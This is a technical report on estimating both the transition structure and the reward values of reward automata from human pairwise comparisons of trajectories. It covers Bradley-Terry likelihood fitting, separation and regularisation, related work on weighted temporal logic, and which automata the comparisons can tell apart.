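# Fitting the structure and reward values of automata to trajectory comparisons

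## What are reward automata, and what do comparisons of trajectories say about them?

A reward automaton is a finite-state machine that scores behaviour. It reads a sequence of events one at a time, moves among a small number of internal states, and outputs a number, the reward, at every step. Because the internal state depends on earlier events, the same event can produce different rewards. For example, reaching a treasure might produce a reward only if the key came first. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced these automata in 2018 as "reward machines", a name papers still often use.

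Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the agent's current state and action. Many tasks break this assumption. For example, an agent that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office should be rewarded for entering the office only if it has already fetched the coffee. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a reward machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again, so the standard algorithms work once the agent can see the machine's state along with the environment's.

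Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that writing down a reward automaton can be hard even for someone who knows the reward function. An alternative is to show people pairs of recorded behaviours, ask which they prefer, and infer the automaton that best explains their answers. This means estimating together how events move the automaton between its states and the reward for each move.

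### Trajectories, labels and the key-and-treasure example

A trajectory is the record of one run, an alternating sequence of environment states and agent actions. A labelling function assigns each step a label, which is a symbol for what happened in that step that could affect the reward. Xu and colleagues let a label be a set of true statements about the step, but here a label is a single word, such as "key". The automaton takes only the labels as input, so two trajectories with the same label sequence always receive the same rewards, even if their states and actions differ.

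The automaton has a finite set of states, which are distinct from the environment's states, and it starts in one of them. A transition table lists the next automaton state for every combination of current automaton state and label. The reward values are real numbers. The number of states and the transition table make up the structure, which *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) calls a "reward machine model", a machine with its rewards removed. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards it collects. A comparison is one answer from a person about which of two trajectories they prefer.

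The example used throughout has three labels: k (the agent picks up a key), t (it reaches the treasure) and n (nothing of interest happens). Its automaton has two states: q0, in which the agent has no key, and q1, in which it has one. The automaton starts in q0.

| Current state | Label k | Label t | Label n |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (no key) | go to q1, pay 0 | stay in q0, pay 0 | stay in q0, pay 0 |
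| q1 (key held) | stay in q1, pay 0 | stay in q1, pay 1 | stay in q1, pay 0 |

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tested almost exactly this task. Their agent moves around a plane and must enter a key zone before the treasure zone pays anything, while the environment state contains only its x and y position. (They trained on synthetic labels giving each trajectory's total return, so their results are not evidence about comparisons.)

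On the trajectory "k t", the automaton reads k in q0, outputs a reward of 0 and moves to q1, where it reads t and outputs 1, so the return is 1. On "t k", it reads t in q0, outputs 0 and stays there, then reads k, outputs 0 and moves to q1. The return is 0 because the treasure came before the automaton reached q1.

If the return is an undiscounted sum, a reward that depends only on the current label cannot reproduce this difference. Both trajectories collect the same two rewards, one for k and one for t, in a different order, so their sums are equal. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes the return depend on order. But with a factor of 0.99, the reward for k would have to exceed the reward for t by 100 to create a gap of 1 between the two trajectories. Such a reward would also rank picking up a key far above reaching the treasure, which makes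 little sense.

### Rewards on transitions and rewards on states

The table above puts rewards on transitions, so each reward depends on the current state and the label just read. Automata theorists call this kind of automaton a Mealy machine. In a Moore machine, each state has its own reward, which the automaton gives on entering that state. The two forms can express the same reward functions. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) rely on this in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, where they learn a Moore machine and then convert it into a reward machine.

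Going from states to transitions is easy. Give every transition the reward of the state it enters, and the number of states stays the same. (If the Moore machine also pays for its starting state, that adds the same constant to every trajectory, and the constant cancels when a person compares two of them.)

Converting in the other direction, from rewards on transitions to rewards on states, can add states. A Moore state has only one reward, so any state that transitions enter with different rewards has to be split into copies. In the example, every transition into q0 gives reward 0, so q0 stays a single state. Transitions into q1 give reward 0 on k and n but 1 on t, so q1 splits into a copy with reward 0, entered on k or n, and a copy with reward 1, entered on t. Both copies mean "key held", so the Moore version has three states even though the task needs only one bit of memory.

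*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a third convention, which attaches the reward to a pair of states, the one the machine leaves and the one it enters. Under that definition all three loops at q1 would need the same reward, so the example again needs a third state. A count of states therefore means little without knowing where the rewards are attached. From here on, this report attaches rewards to transitions unless a source attaches them elsewhere.

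### The Bradley-Terry model

To connect returns to answers one needs an assumption about how people choose. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, lay out the usual family of assumptions. The probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is a non-decreasing function of the difference between their returns, and the probabilities of the two possible answers sum to 1. If the function is a step, the person always picks the higher return and tosses a coin on ties. If it is the logistic curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

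P(A preferred to B) = σ(β [G(A) − G(B)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here G is the return and β is the choice sharpness, which sets how reliably people choose the trajectory with the higher return. The returns of "k t" and "t k" differ by 1, so the automaton predicts that people choose "k t" 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 2, and over 99% with β = 5. Any reward that depends on the label alone predicts 50%, whatever β is. Predictions depend only on the product of β and the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β therefore changes no prediction, so one can fix β at 1 and let the rewards set the scale.

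Fitting a reward under this model is routine when the reward is an ordinary function of state and action. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) summarises the standard practice of collecting triples of two trajectories and an answer, then adjusting the reward function to minimise the cross-entropy between predicted and actual answers, which is the same as maximising the likelihood. The model is the common starting point, although it is doubtful that people always choose this way. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that limited attention can make the fitted reward rank a worse option above a better one.

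### The joint problem

An automaton with n states and m labels has a transition table δ, whose n × m entries are states, and a reward vector w, whose n × m entries are real numbers. The count vector c(A; δ) gives the number of times the automaton uses each transition while reading a trajectory A. The return of A is the dot product w · c(A; δ).

The data are N comparisons. Call the trajectory the person preferred in the i-th comparison Aᵢ and the other one Bᵢ. The joint problem is to choose δ and w so as to maximise the log-likelihood

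L(δ, w) = Σᵢ log σ(β w · [c(Aᵢ; δ) − c(Bᵢ; δ)]),

where the sum runs over all N comparisons, δ ranges over the finite set of transition tables, and w ranges over all real vectors of length nm.

In the example, the count vectors list the six transitions in the order k, t, n from q0, then k, t, n from q1. The count vector of "k t" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and that of "t k" is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is (0, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0), so the comparison gives information only about the value of the treasure with the key minus its value without the key.

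Drago and colleagues also represent a comparison as a difference between two trajectory vectors, for rewards on combinations of state, action and time step. Their vectors are known before fitting starts. The joint problem is harder because the vectors depend on δ, which is also unknown. If δ has the key transition wrong, say by leaving the automaton in q0 when it reads k, both trajectories have the count vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The difference is then zero, so the prediction is 50% for every choice of w.

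Suppose 100 people compare "k t" with "t k" and 73 choose "k t". Under the faulty table, the best possible log-likelihood is 100 × log 0.5, or about −69.3. Under the correct table, with the rewards given above and β = 1, it is about −58.3. The difference of 11 is the evidence for the second state, and it appears only when someone tries the correct table with suitable rewards.

The rewards w and the transition table δ require different fitting methods. With δ fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in w, so any local maximum is also a global one. The transition table is discrete, so it can't be fitted by following a gradient. With n states and m labels there are n^(nm) possible tables, which is 64 for two states and three labels but about a trillion for four states and five labels, counting tables that differ only in the names of the states separately. The likelihood alone can't be used to choose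 n, because an extra state never makes the best fit worse. An analyst has to fix n in advance or penalize extra states.

### Why comparisons are weaker evidence than observed rewards

Most published methods for learning reward machines assume that the learner can see the reward at every step. Xu and colleagues work with pairs of a label sequence and the matching reward sequence, and reject the current machine as soon as its output differs from a reward sequence the agent received. Step-by-step rewards are strong evidence. For example, if an agent runs "t k t" and receives 0, 0, 1, then the label t has produced two different rewards in a single run, which is impossible in a machine with only one state.

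A comparison gives at most one bit of information about the total rewards of two trajectories. The answer "k t over t k" does not show which step produced the difference, or how large it was. A machine that gives a penalty of 1 for reaching the treasure without the key, and no other rewards, predicts the same 73%. So does a machine with a different structure, which tracks whether the agent has already reached the treasure and gives a reward of 1 for picking up the key before that. Further comparisons would distinguish these machines ("t" against "n" tests for the penalty, "k" against "n" for the key reward), but someone has to ask for them, whereas observing the rewards on the original two trajectories would have been enough. Noise reduces the information further. If a person picks the higher return only 73% of the time, one answer carries roughly a sixth of a bit about which return is higher.

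Even error-free comparisons don't always reveal which of two steps is worth more. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) works out what such comparisons imply about single steps when the value of a sequence is the sum of its steps' values. Suppose a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, and still prefers A after each gains one more step. The step added to A may still be worth less than the step added to B, because A was already ahead. Asking whether each added step improved its own trajectory settles which was worth more, unless both steps help or both hurt. In those cases the algorithm has to guess and may need to backtrack.

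Drago and colleagues give lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed in a simpler, memoryless setting, where each state-action pair has a separate reward at each time step. If the learner picks all its comparisons in advance, some problems need at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 of them, even with error-free answers, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With ten state-action pairs and ten steps, that is 450 comparisons for a reward that has only 100 entries to observe. Choosing each comparison based on earlier answers can help, and the corresponding lower bound grows only as HSA log(SA).

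They gave up on history-dependent rewards because, if a person's valuation of trajectories can be any function, the learner has to include every possible trajectory in some comparison, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. A reward automaton is a compromise between that case and the memoryless one. For example, there are 59,049 label sequences of length ten over three labels, and a two-state automaton assigns rewards to all of them using one of 64 possible transition tables and six reward values.

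### Answers as constraints

Some methods treat comparisons as constraints instead of maximising a likelihood. REMAP, the algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, and QUINTIC, its successor in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, use a constraint solver to find a smallest automaton that satisfies every answer. Both choose their own questions, and both also need a teacher who can inspect a proposed automaton and either approve it or return a sequence on which it is wrong. They offer guarantees that no likelihood method for this problem has. Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the minimal correct automaton after a polynomial number of questions. But a single mistaken answer, such as "t k" when the person meant "k t", permanently rules out the true automaton. With a likelihood, the same mistake lowers the log-likelihood of the true automaton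 by about 1.3, and a few correct answers to the same question outweigh it. Real people contradict themselves, so for their data this tolerance seems more useful than the guarantee.

### What researchers have published

As of December 2026, no published system appears to fit both the structure and the reward values of a general reward automaton to trajectory comparisons, using free real-valued rewards and a Bradley-Terry likelihood. Separate lines of work cover the individual parts of this problem, but mostly use other kinds of data.

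QUINTIC's data come closest to this setting. It learns the transition table and the per-state outputs from comparisons, and the value of a sequence can be the sum of those outputs. It learned all 25 target automata that Hsiung and colleagues tested, but a program that knew the target answered every question without error, and the learner knew beforehand the finite set of possible outputs. REMAP is less similar because it values a sequence by the class of its final state instead of summing outputs. Rahmani and Fu (2025) also value a sequence by its final state in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, where they learn from a fixed batch of noise-free comparisons. Their automaton's ranking of final states can leave some outcomes incomparable, which no numerical return allows, and they contrast their approach with Bradley-Terry methods on those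 grounds. They also prove that deciding whether an automaton with at most k states fits the comparisons is NP-complete. Xu and colleagues note the same hardness for observed rewards, so the difficulty of learning the structure does not come from the comparisons alone.

The closest work in method is *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024), which searches over the transition table and the reward table together, under a probabilistic model of noisy choice. This is the same joint problem, except that the data are demonstrations (recordings of an expert's actions) instead of comparisons. The method assumes that the number of states and the set of possible reward values are known. Scoring a candidate machine would take less computation with comparisons, because it only requires running the machine over the label sequences and adding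 up the rewards, while scoring it against demonstrations requires working out optimal behaviour under it.

Other work on demonstrations and policies starts from different information. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) takes the structure as given and infers the reward values from demonstrations. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the machine from state trajectories and information about the agent's policy, without being given even the labels.

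Gradient descent can avoid the discrete search. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) replaces the transition table with probabilities and trains the model on input sequences paired with target outputs. Early and colleagues use a recurrent neural network to estimate hidden memory and rewards together from return labels. Neither method trains on comparisons, but both could if the loss function were replaced with the Bradley-Terry loss, with no change to the model. *RLAF* (2025) instead starts with an automaton that someone has already written, uses it in place of a person to rank trajectories, and learns a reward from the rankings.

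Research on weighted temporal logic does fit numbers to human-style preferences inside a fixed symbolic structure. The structure is a formula that expresses a statement such as "always avoid the wall and eventually reach the goal", with adjustable weights on its parts. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) learns such weights for a robot navigation task and for Formula 1 race data, and lists the need for an expert to write the formula among its limitations. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, then asked which rankings the weights can produce once the formula is fixed. In one of their examples, a simple formula can produce only 7 of the 24 possible rankings of four signals, whatever its weights. Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" makes all 24 possible. Using "and" instead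 adds just as many weights but no new rankings, although all three formulas mean the same in ordinary true-or-false logic. Automata are different objects, but the faulty key transition above fails in the same way, and tuning only the reward values would never reveal the cause.

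## How are the reward values estimated when the automaton is known?

When the transition table is known, only the reward values need to be estimated, which is the easier half of the joint problem. It reduces to logistic regression, a standard statistical method. However, the comparison answers can still be too one-sided to determine some rewards, or provide no information about them.

### Counting transitions

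The automaton's path depends on the labels and the transition table, not on the rewards, so one can run it over every trajectory before choosing any reward values. On "n t k t n t", the key-and-treasure automaton reads n and t in q0, moves to q1 on k, then reads t, n and t in q1. With the transitions in the same order as before (k, t, n from q0, then k, t, n from q1), the count vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1).

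Steps that use the same transition earn the same reward, which is why the return is the dot product w · c(A). With a reward of 1 for the treasure with the key and 0 for everything else, this trajectory has a return of 2. (Discounting changes little: each use counts as a power of the discount factor instead of as 1, and the return is still linear in w.)

For the i-th comparison, let xᵢ = c(Aᵢ) − c(Bᵢ), the counts of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that Aᵢ is preferred to Bᵢ is σ(β w · xᵢ). This is a logistic regression with the entries of xᵢ as inputs and the rewards w as coefficients.

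Ordinary logistic regression also adds a constant, the intercept, to w · xᵢ. It doesn't belong here, because two trajectories with equal counts have equal returns, so the model should predict 50%. The preferred trajectory also always comes first in this notation, so a large intercept could predict every answer without any rewards. An intercept makes sense only if A means the trajectory that people saw first, in which case it measures a bias towards the first option. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes such an order effect in taste tests.

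### The loss and its shape

The loss is the negative log-likelihood:

ℓ(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−β w · xᵢ)).

Write pᵢ = σ(β w · xᵢ) for the predicted probability of the i-th answer. The gradient is

∇ℓ(w) = −β Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) xᵢ.

A step of gradient descent moves the rewards along each xᵢ by an amount proportional to 1 − pᵢ, so badly predicted answers count most. Setting the gradient to zero and rearranging gives

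Σᵢ c(Aᵢ) = Σᵢ [pᵢ c(Aᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) c(Bᵢ)].

The left side counts how often the preferred trajectories used each transition, and the right side is how often the fitted model expects them to. The best fit makes the two agree for every transition. (In sport, where the Bradley-Terry model rates teams, the same condition makes each team's expected number of wins equal its actual number.)

Differentiating again gives the matrix of second derivatives:

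∇²ℓ(w) = β² Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The curvature of the loss in the direction of any vector v is β² Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v · xᵢ)². No term in this sum can be negative, so the loss is convex. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives the same result for any reward that is linear in known features, and extends the method to comparisons of whole trajectories. Count vectors are known features once the table is fixed.

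The curvature is zero in any direction v for which v · xᵢ = 0 in every comparison, so the data contain no information about that combination of rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks roughly as the square root of the ratio of the number of rewards to the number of comparisons, but it applies only along directions that the comparisons cover.

Errors in the fitted rewards matter once an agent acts on them. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest fitted reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than choosing the best action, however many comparisons there are. If the estimates are lowered for options that the comparisons barely cover, the shortfall shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. In an automaton, one or two comparisons that favour a rare transition by chance can give it a high fitted reward, and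 an agent would then seek it out.

### The example, worked through

For "k t" against "t k", x = (0, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0), so the comparison measures only the gap D between the rewards for the treasure with and without the key.

If 73 of 100 people choose "k t" and β is 1, the loss is 73 log(1 + e^(−D)) + 27 log(1 + e^D). This is smallest when σ(D) = 0.73, which gives D = ln(73/27), or about 0.99. The standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27), about 0.23, so even with 100 answers the 95% interval for D is wide, from roughly 0.55 to 1.44.

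The comparisons also don't determine the individual rewards. Gradient descent starting from all zeros ends with about +0.50 for the treasure with the key, −0.50 for the treasure without it, and 0 for the other four transitions. Rewards of 0.99 and 0 for the treasure with and without the key would fit just as well, and some ambiguities of this kind remain no matter how many comparisons are used.

With several questions, the answers can also reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer "k t t" to "k t", and 73 of 100 prefer "k t t t" to "k t". The first difference in return is one treasure reward and the second is two, so no single value fits both results. The best-fitting value is about 0.61, which predicts 65% and 77%. People who want a second treasure but don't care about a third would answer like this, and representing them takes more automaton states. Because the loss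 is convex, the misfit must come from chance or a wrong table rather than a poor optimiser, and a search over tables depends on being able to conclude this.

### When the answers all point one way

If all 100 people choose "k t", the loss is 100 log(1 + e^(−D)), which keeps falling as D grows, so it has no minimum and the estimate of D is infinite. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who wins all five games. The likelihood is highest when that player's chance of winning is exactly 1, but five games are hardly enough to justify certainty.

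With many rewards, the problem is harder to spot. Butler and Whelan use a classification from earlier work on logistic regression, which carries over to automata. Separation is complete if some reward vector gives every preferred trajectory a higher return than its rival. Multiplying that vector by larger and larger numbers then drives the loss to zero. Separation is quasi-complete if some reward vector gives every preferred trajectory a return at least as high as its rival's, with at least one pair equal and at least one pair unequal. Some predicted probabilities then reach 1 while others stay below it. If the data show neither pattern, the estimates are finite for every combination of rewards that the comparisons test.

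A transition's reward can grow without limit if the preferred trajectories use it more often than their rivals in some comparisons and less often in none. Rare events easily produce this pattern, because a transition that appears in only three comparisons needs only three answers in its favour. This is a simple sign of separation, which a linear program can check for in general. Running the fit without checking is risky. Butler and Whelan note that infinite estimates are the usual reason an iterative routine hits its iteration limit, and the rewards it then returns depend on when it stopped.

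### Keeping the estimates finite

Several methods keep the estimated reward values finite, but they give different estimates. This table shows the estimates of D in the example, with β = 1.

| Method | 73 of 100 choose "k t" | 100 of 100 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.99 | infinite | infinite |
| Ridge penalty, λ = 1 | 0.95 | 3.36 | 1.18 |
| Half an imaginary answer on each side | 0.98 | 5.30 | 2.40 |
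| Every reward between −1 and 1 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The ridge penalty adds λ Σⱼ wⱼ² to the loss. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) explains that this is equivalent to assuming each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance inversely proportional to λ. Here λ = 1, which gives a variance of one half. The penalty barely changes the estimate when 73 of 100 answers favor the same trajectory. With the penalty, five unanimous answers count as much weaker evidence than a hundred (the predictions are 76% and 97%). The penalty also sets the reward to exactly zero for any transition that no comparison tests, and a reader of the finished automaton could easily mistake that zero for a finding.

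The same paper warns that applying one penalty to every coefficient requires inputs on a common scale. Counts often differ widely. For example, an agent may go round the "nothing happens" loop fifty times and reach the treasure once. The counts could reasonably be left unscaled, since rewards per use already share a unit, but the penalty would then do little to limit the total reward from a loop repeated many times.

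Imaginary answers are easier to explain to a non-statistician. Glickman adds δ wins and δ losses to every pair of competitors, and suggests choosing δ according to how much a single result should count. If one competitor has won the only real comparison in a pair, its predicted chance of winning the next is 75% with δ = 1/2 and 99% with δ = 1/98. In a second version, every competitor also plays an imaginary opponent of strength zero. For an automaton, this would mean comparing one use of each transition with a reward of zero, including transitions that no real comparison tests. These comparisons act much like the ridge penalty for small rewards, but their penalty grows more slowly for large ones, so it shrinks rewards that really are large by less.

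Glickman fitted all these methods to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season and found that tuned versions gave nearly the same team strengths as ridge. But the ordinary estimates were already finite for those data, so the test provides little evidence about how the methods compare on separated data. The estimates from separated data depend largely on the strength of the penalty, as the middle column of the table suggests. Glickman recommends choosing that strength by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and checking predictions on the rest), but warns that small or highly separated data sets may not contain enough information for this.

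Two papers give some theoretical guidance on which penalty to use. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that a penalty based on Jeffreys' prior, a standard "uninformative" prior, gives finite estimates in logistic regression and pulls the predictions towards 50%. When all the answers are to the same question, this penalty is identical to adding half an answer to each side. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) looks for priors on team strengths that meet certain consistency conditions, such as not changing when a team drops out. Two priors that meet them are the normal distribution, which corresponds to ridge, and the generalised logistic distribution that the imaginary opponent implies.

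Bounds are cruder because, with every reward between −1 and 1, unanimous answers push D to 2 whether five people answered or a hundred. The model then predicts 88% agreement even when all hundred people agreed, so the estimate reflects the bound more than the data. Zhu and colleagues need a bound on the length of the reward vector to keep pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and therefore the curvature, away from zero. Bounds are most useful for expressing something the analyst knows, for example that reaching the treasure without the key is never worth a positive reward. Any such linear constraint leaves the problem convex.

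### Choice sharpness and the size of the rewards

Since predictions depend only on the product βw, the data can't separate how much people value things (w) from how consistently they choose (β). Suppose one person picks "k t" 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time. The second may value the key twice as much, or may have the same values and a β twice as large, and asking more questions won't show which. The ratios between rewards can still be estimated, because they are the same whatever β is.

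Instead of setting β to 1, an analyst can fix the size of the rewards, for example by making their absolute values sum to 1, and let β vary. In the example the two treasure rewards could then be +0.5 and −0.5, with β at 0.99. If all 100 people choose "k t", the rewards can stay where they are while β goes to infinity. That may be acceptable, since an agent that simply maximises its return behaves the same way when someone doubles every reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) fixes the scale like this when it assumes error-free answers. A linear program finds weights that satisfy every comparison, and the method then rescales them. For noisy answers it fits a linear reward with the cross-entropy loss above. (In its experiments with natural-language specifications, a language model supplied the answers in place of people.)

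The choice of β matters when the rewards are penalised. If a program fits β and the rewards together, it can shrink the rewards towards zero and raise β to compensate, which removes the penalty's effect. So β has to stay fixed, and λ can be interpreted only if β is known. Raising β from 1 to 2 with the same λ weakens the penalty on the product βw by a factor of four.

### Fixed formulas with adjustable weights

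The closest published work that uses human comparisons seems to be the research on weighted temporal logic mentioned earlier. It builds on signal temporal logic, which also scores how strongly a trajectory satisfies a formula, with positive scores for satisfying it and negative ones for violating it. "And" and "always" take the lowest score among their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest.

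Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, added positive weights that the user sets by hand to express importance. In their example, a car has to reach a goal, avoid a blocked stretch of road and stay in its lane, but can't do all three. The weights determine which violation counts as worse. They can't turn a violation into a success, because a positive weight never changes the sign of a score.

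Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, learned the weights from comparisons. Eight participants each judged 50 pairs of simulated drives in two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, and every drive obeyed the traffic rules. The researchers looked for weights that put as many pairs as possible in the right order. The score is built from minimums and maximums, unlike a return, so the problem isn't convex. They tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best set, and also tried gradient descent on a smoothed version of the objective, but neither method is guaranteed to find the best weights.

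| Method | Stop sign, test accuracy | Pedestrian crossing, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted formula, gradient descent | 72.4% | too slow to run |
| Bradley-Terry with general signal features | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 76.7% | 88.7% |

Each test set had only 15 pairs, so the differences at the stop sign are too small to mean much. The safety results differ far more. The weighted formula always scores a legal drive above an illegal one, by construction. In a test on one participant's data, the Bradley-Terry model did so only 40% of the time after training on legal drives alone, and adding 50 legal-illegal pairs to the training data raised this to 87%. A reward automaton with free reward values has no such built-in guarantee, although constraints on the rewards could provide some protection.

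The scale is ambiguous here too, because multiplying the outermost weights by a positive constant doesn't change any ordering. Karagulle and colleagues prove that the weights never need to exceed 1. Their objective counts correctly ordered pairs and contains no probabilities, so unanimous answers don't push the weights to infinity, but it also doesn't distinguish a 51% majority from a 99% majority.

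*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* replaces the random search with an exact method. Taking logarithms turns products of weights and scores into sums, and it leaves the minimums and maximums in the same places because the logarithm is increasing. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the method first removes parts of the formula that can't affect the result because their sign differs from that of the overall score. The remaining problem is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can in principle solve to a proven optimum.

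In the robot navigation test, the researchers wrote three sets of answers to the same five pairs, and reversing one answer was enough to change the robot's path. The Formula 1 data were finishing orders at Monza, not anyone's preferences. The researchers trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested on the 2025 race. With cars that failed to start or finish left out, the solver ordered 92.9% of training pairs correctly, against an average of 86.7% for random sampling. On the 2025 race it scored 81.7% against 82.5%, so its closer fit to the training data did not improve its predictions. With those cars included, it did better on the test race, at 85.3% against 78.8%. But when the researchers removed the lap-time part of the formula, training accuracy rose to 90.2% and test accuracy fell to 64.7%. The solver had a four-hour limit, so these weights may not be optimal.

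In their 2026 work on rankings, Karagulle and colleagues developed a test for whether adjusting the weights can produce every possible ranking of a given set of trajectories. A set that passes can be ranked in every order, but so might a set that fails. The robot navigation formula failed on a set of 12 similar trajectories. The same formula can rank some set of 45 signals in every order, though a real robot might not be able to produce those signals. The maximum may be higher, because 45 was the largest number for which the solver finished within an hour.

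For an automaton with a fixed table, the corresponding question has an exact answer from linear algebra. The reward values can produce every ranking of a set of trajectories if and only if the count vectors are affinely independent, meaning that no vector is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to 1. The six rewards in the example can therefore rank at most seven trajectories in every order, or six if all the trajectories have the same length. (The formula has separate weights for separate time steps, so it has many more numbers to adjust.)

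### Reward machines with missing numbers

Work on other kinds of data also estimates the reward values in a separate step. Shehab and colleagues infer a machine's structure but leave the reward values to earlier methods. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Zhou and Li instead start with a machine written by an engineer, who leaves some numbers as "holes" for an algorithm to fill in from expert demonstrations. The engineer can also add constraints, such as requiring two holes to sum to zero or less, which can stop an agent from accumulating reward by repeating a pair of actions such as opening and closing a door.

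The fitting is more complicated than it would be with comparisons. A neural network learns a reward that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the agent's. A second network proposes values for the holes and is trained to bring the machine's rewards close to the first network's. The agent then trains on the machine's rewards with the most likely values in the holes, and the cycle repeats. Zhou and Li use this indirect method partly because they can't differentiate the machine's output with respect to its holes, which may appear in transition conditions as well as in rewards. If the holes were only in the rewards and the data were comparisons, the convex fit above would be enough.

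Zhou and Li tested the method on three grid-world tasks involving keys, locked doors and hidden objects, with ten demonstrations each. On one task, an agent trained on an ordinary reward machine with hand-picked rewards achieved nothing in five million steps, while an agent trained on the symbolic machine with learned values succeeded. Two standard methods that learn a neural-network reward from demonstrations scored close to zero on all three tasks. With one demonstration instead of ten, the method still produced agents that scored well.

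Much of this success seems to come from the constraints the engineer supplied. Without them, the method failed on the two harder tasks, but constraining only the signs of the reward values was enough to restore similar performance. The experiments also measured how well agents performed. Because many different reward values can lead an agent to the same behaviour, good performance doesn't show that the learned values match what the expert wanted.

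## Which automata can comparisons tell apart, and how many states are justified?

If the transition table is fixed, a convex fit gives the reward values. The table must also be found, but two different tables can give the same predictions for every comparison in a data set. No search can choose between such automata using that data, so it is worth working out beforehand which automata the comparisons can distinguish.

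### When two automata predict the same choices

Suppose two automata give a trajectory A the returns G(A) and G′(A), and both predict choices with the same β. For a comparison of A with B, one predicts σ(β[G(A) − G(B)]) and the other σ(β[G′(A) − G′(B)]). The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so these are equal only if the two differences in return are equal. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses the same fact to show that choice probabilities determine the difference in return between any two trajectories, but not necessarily the reward function. Rearranging gives

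G′(A) − G(A) = G′(B) − G(B).

The offset of trajectory A is G′(A) − G(A). For the two automata to be indistinguishable, any two trajectories that people compare must have the same offset, so if people compare A with B and B with C, all three offsets must match. In a graph with a point for every trajectory and a line for every comparison, the automata are indistinguishable exactly when the offset is constant within each connected group of points. The offset can differ between groups because no comparison joins them.

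### Changes that leave every prediction alone

Renaming an automaton's states does not change any returns. If the starting state keeps its name, the states of an n-state automaton can be named in (n − 1)! ways, or six ways for four states. Renaming is harmless, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* proves that renamed machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy.

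Splitting a state is harmless too. We can split q1 by adding a copy with the same outgoing transitions and rewards, then redirecting some of the transitions into q1 to the copy. The Moore version of the key-and-treasure automaton contains such a split, with two states that both mean "key held".

Parts of the automaton that no compared trajectory reaches are a more serious problem. If the agent never went to the treasure after finding the key, the reward for doing so could be 1 or −1,000 without changing the predictions. An agent trained on the finished automaton may well go there.

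Adding a constant c to every reward changes the return of a trajectory with T steps by cT. If people only compare trajectories of equal length, these terms cancel and the comparisons stay the same. The constant matters when an agent controls when its run ends, because a positive c rewards stalling and a negative c rewards finishing early.

The last kind of change assigns each automaton state q a number φ(q), called a potential, and adds φ(q′) − φ(q) to the reward of every transition from q to q′. Each step after the first subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so a trajectory's return changes only by the potential of its last state minus that of its first. All trajectories start in q0, so the change cancels in a comparison whenever both trajectories end in the same automaton state.

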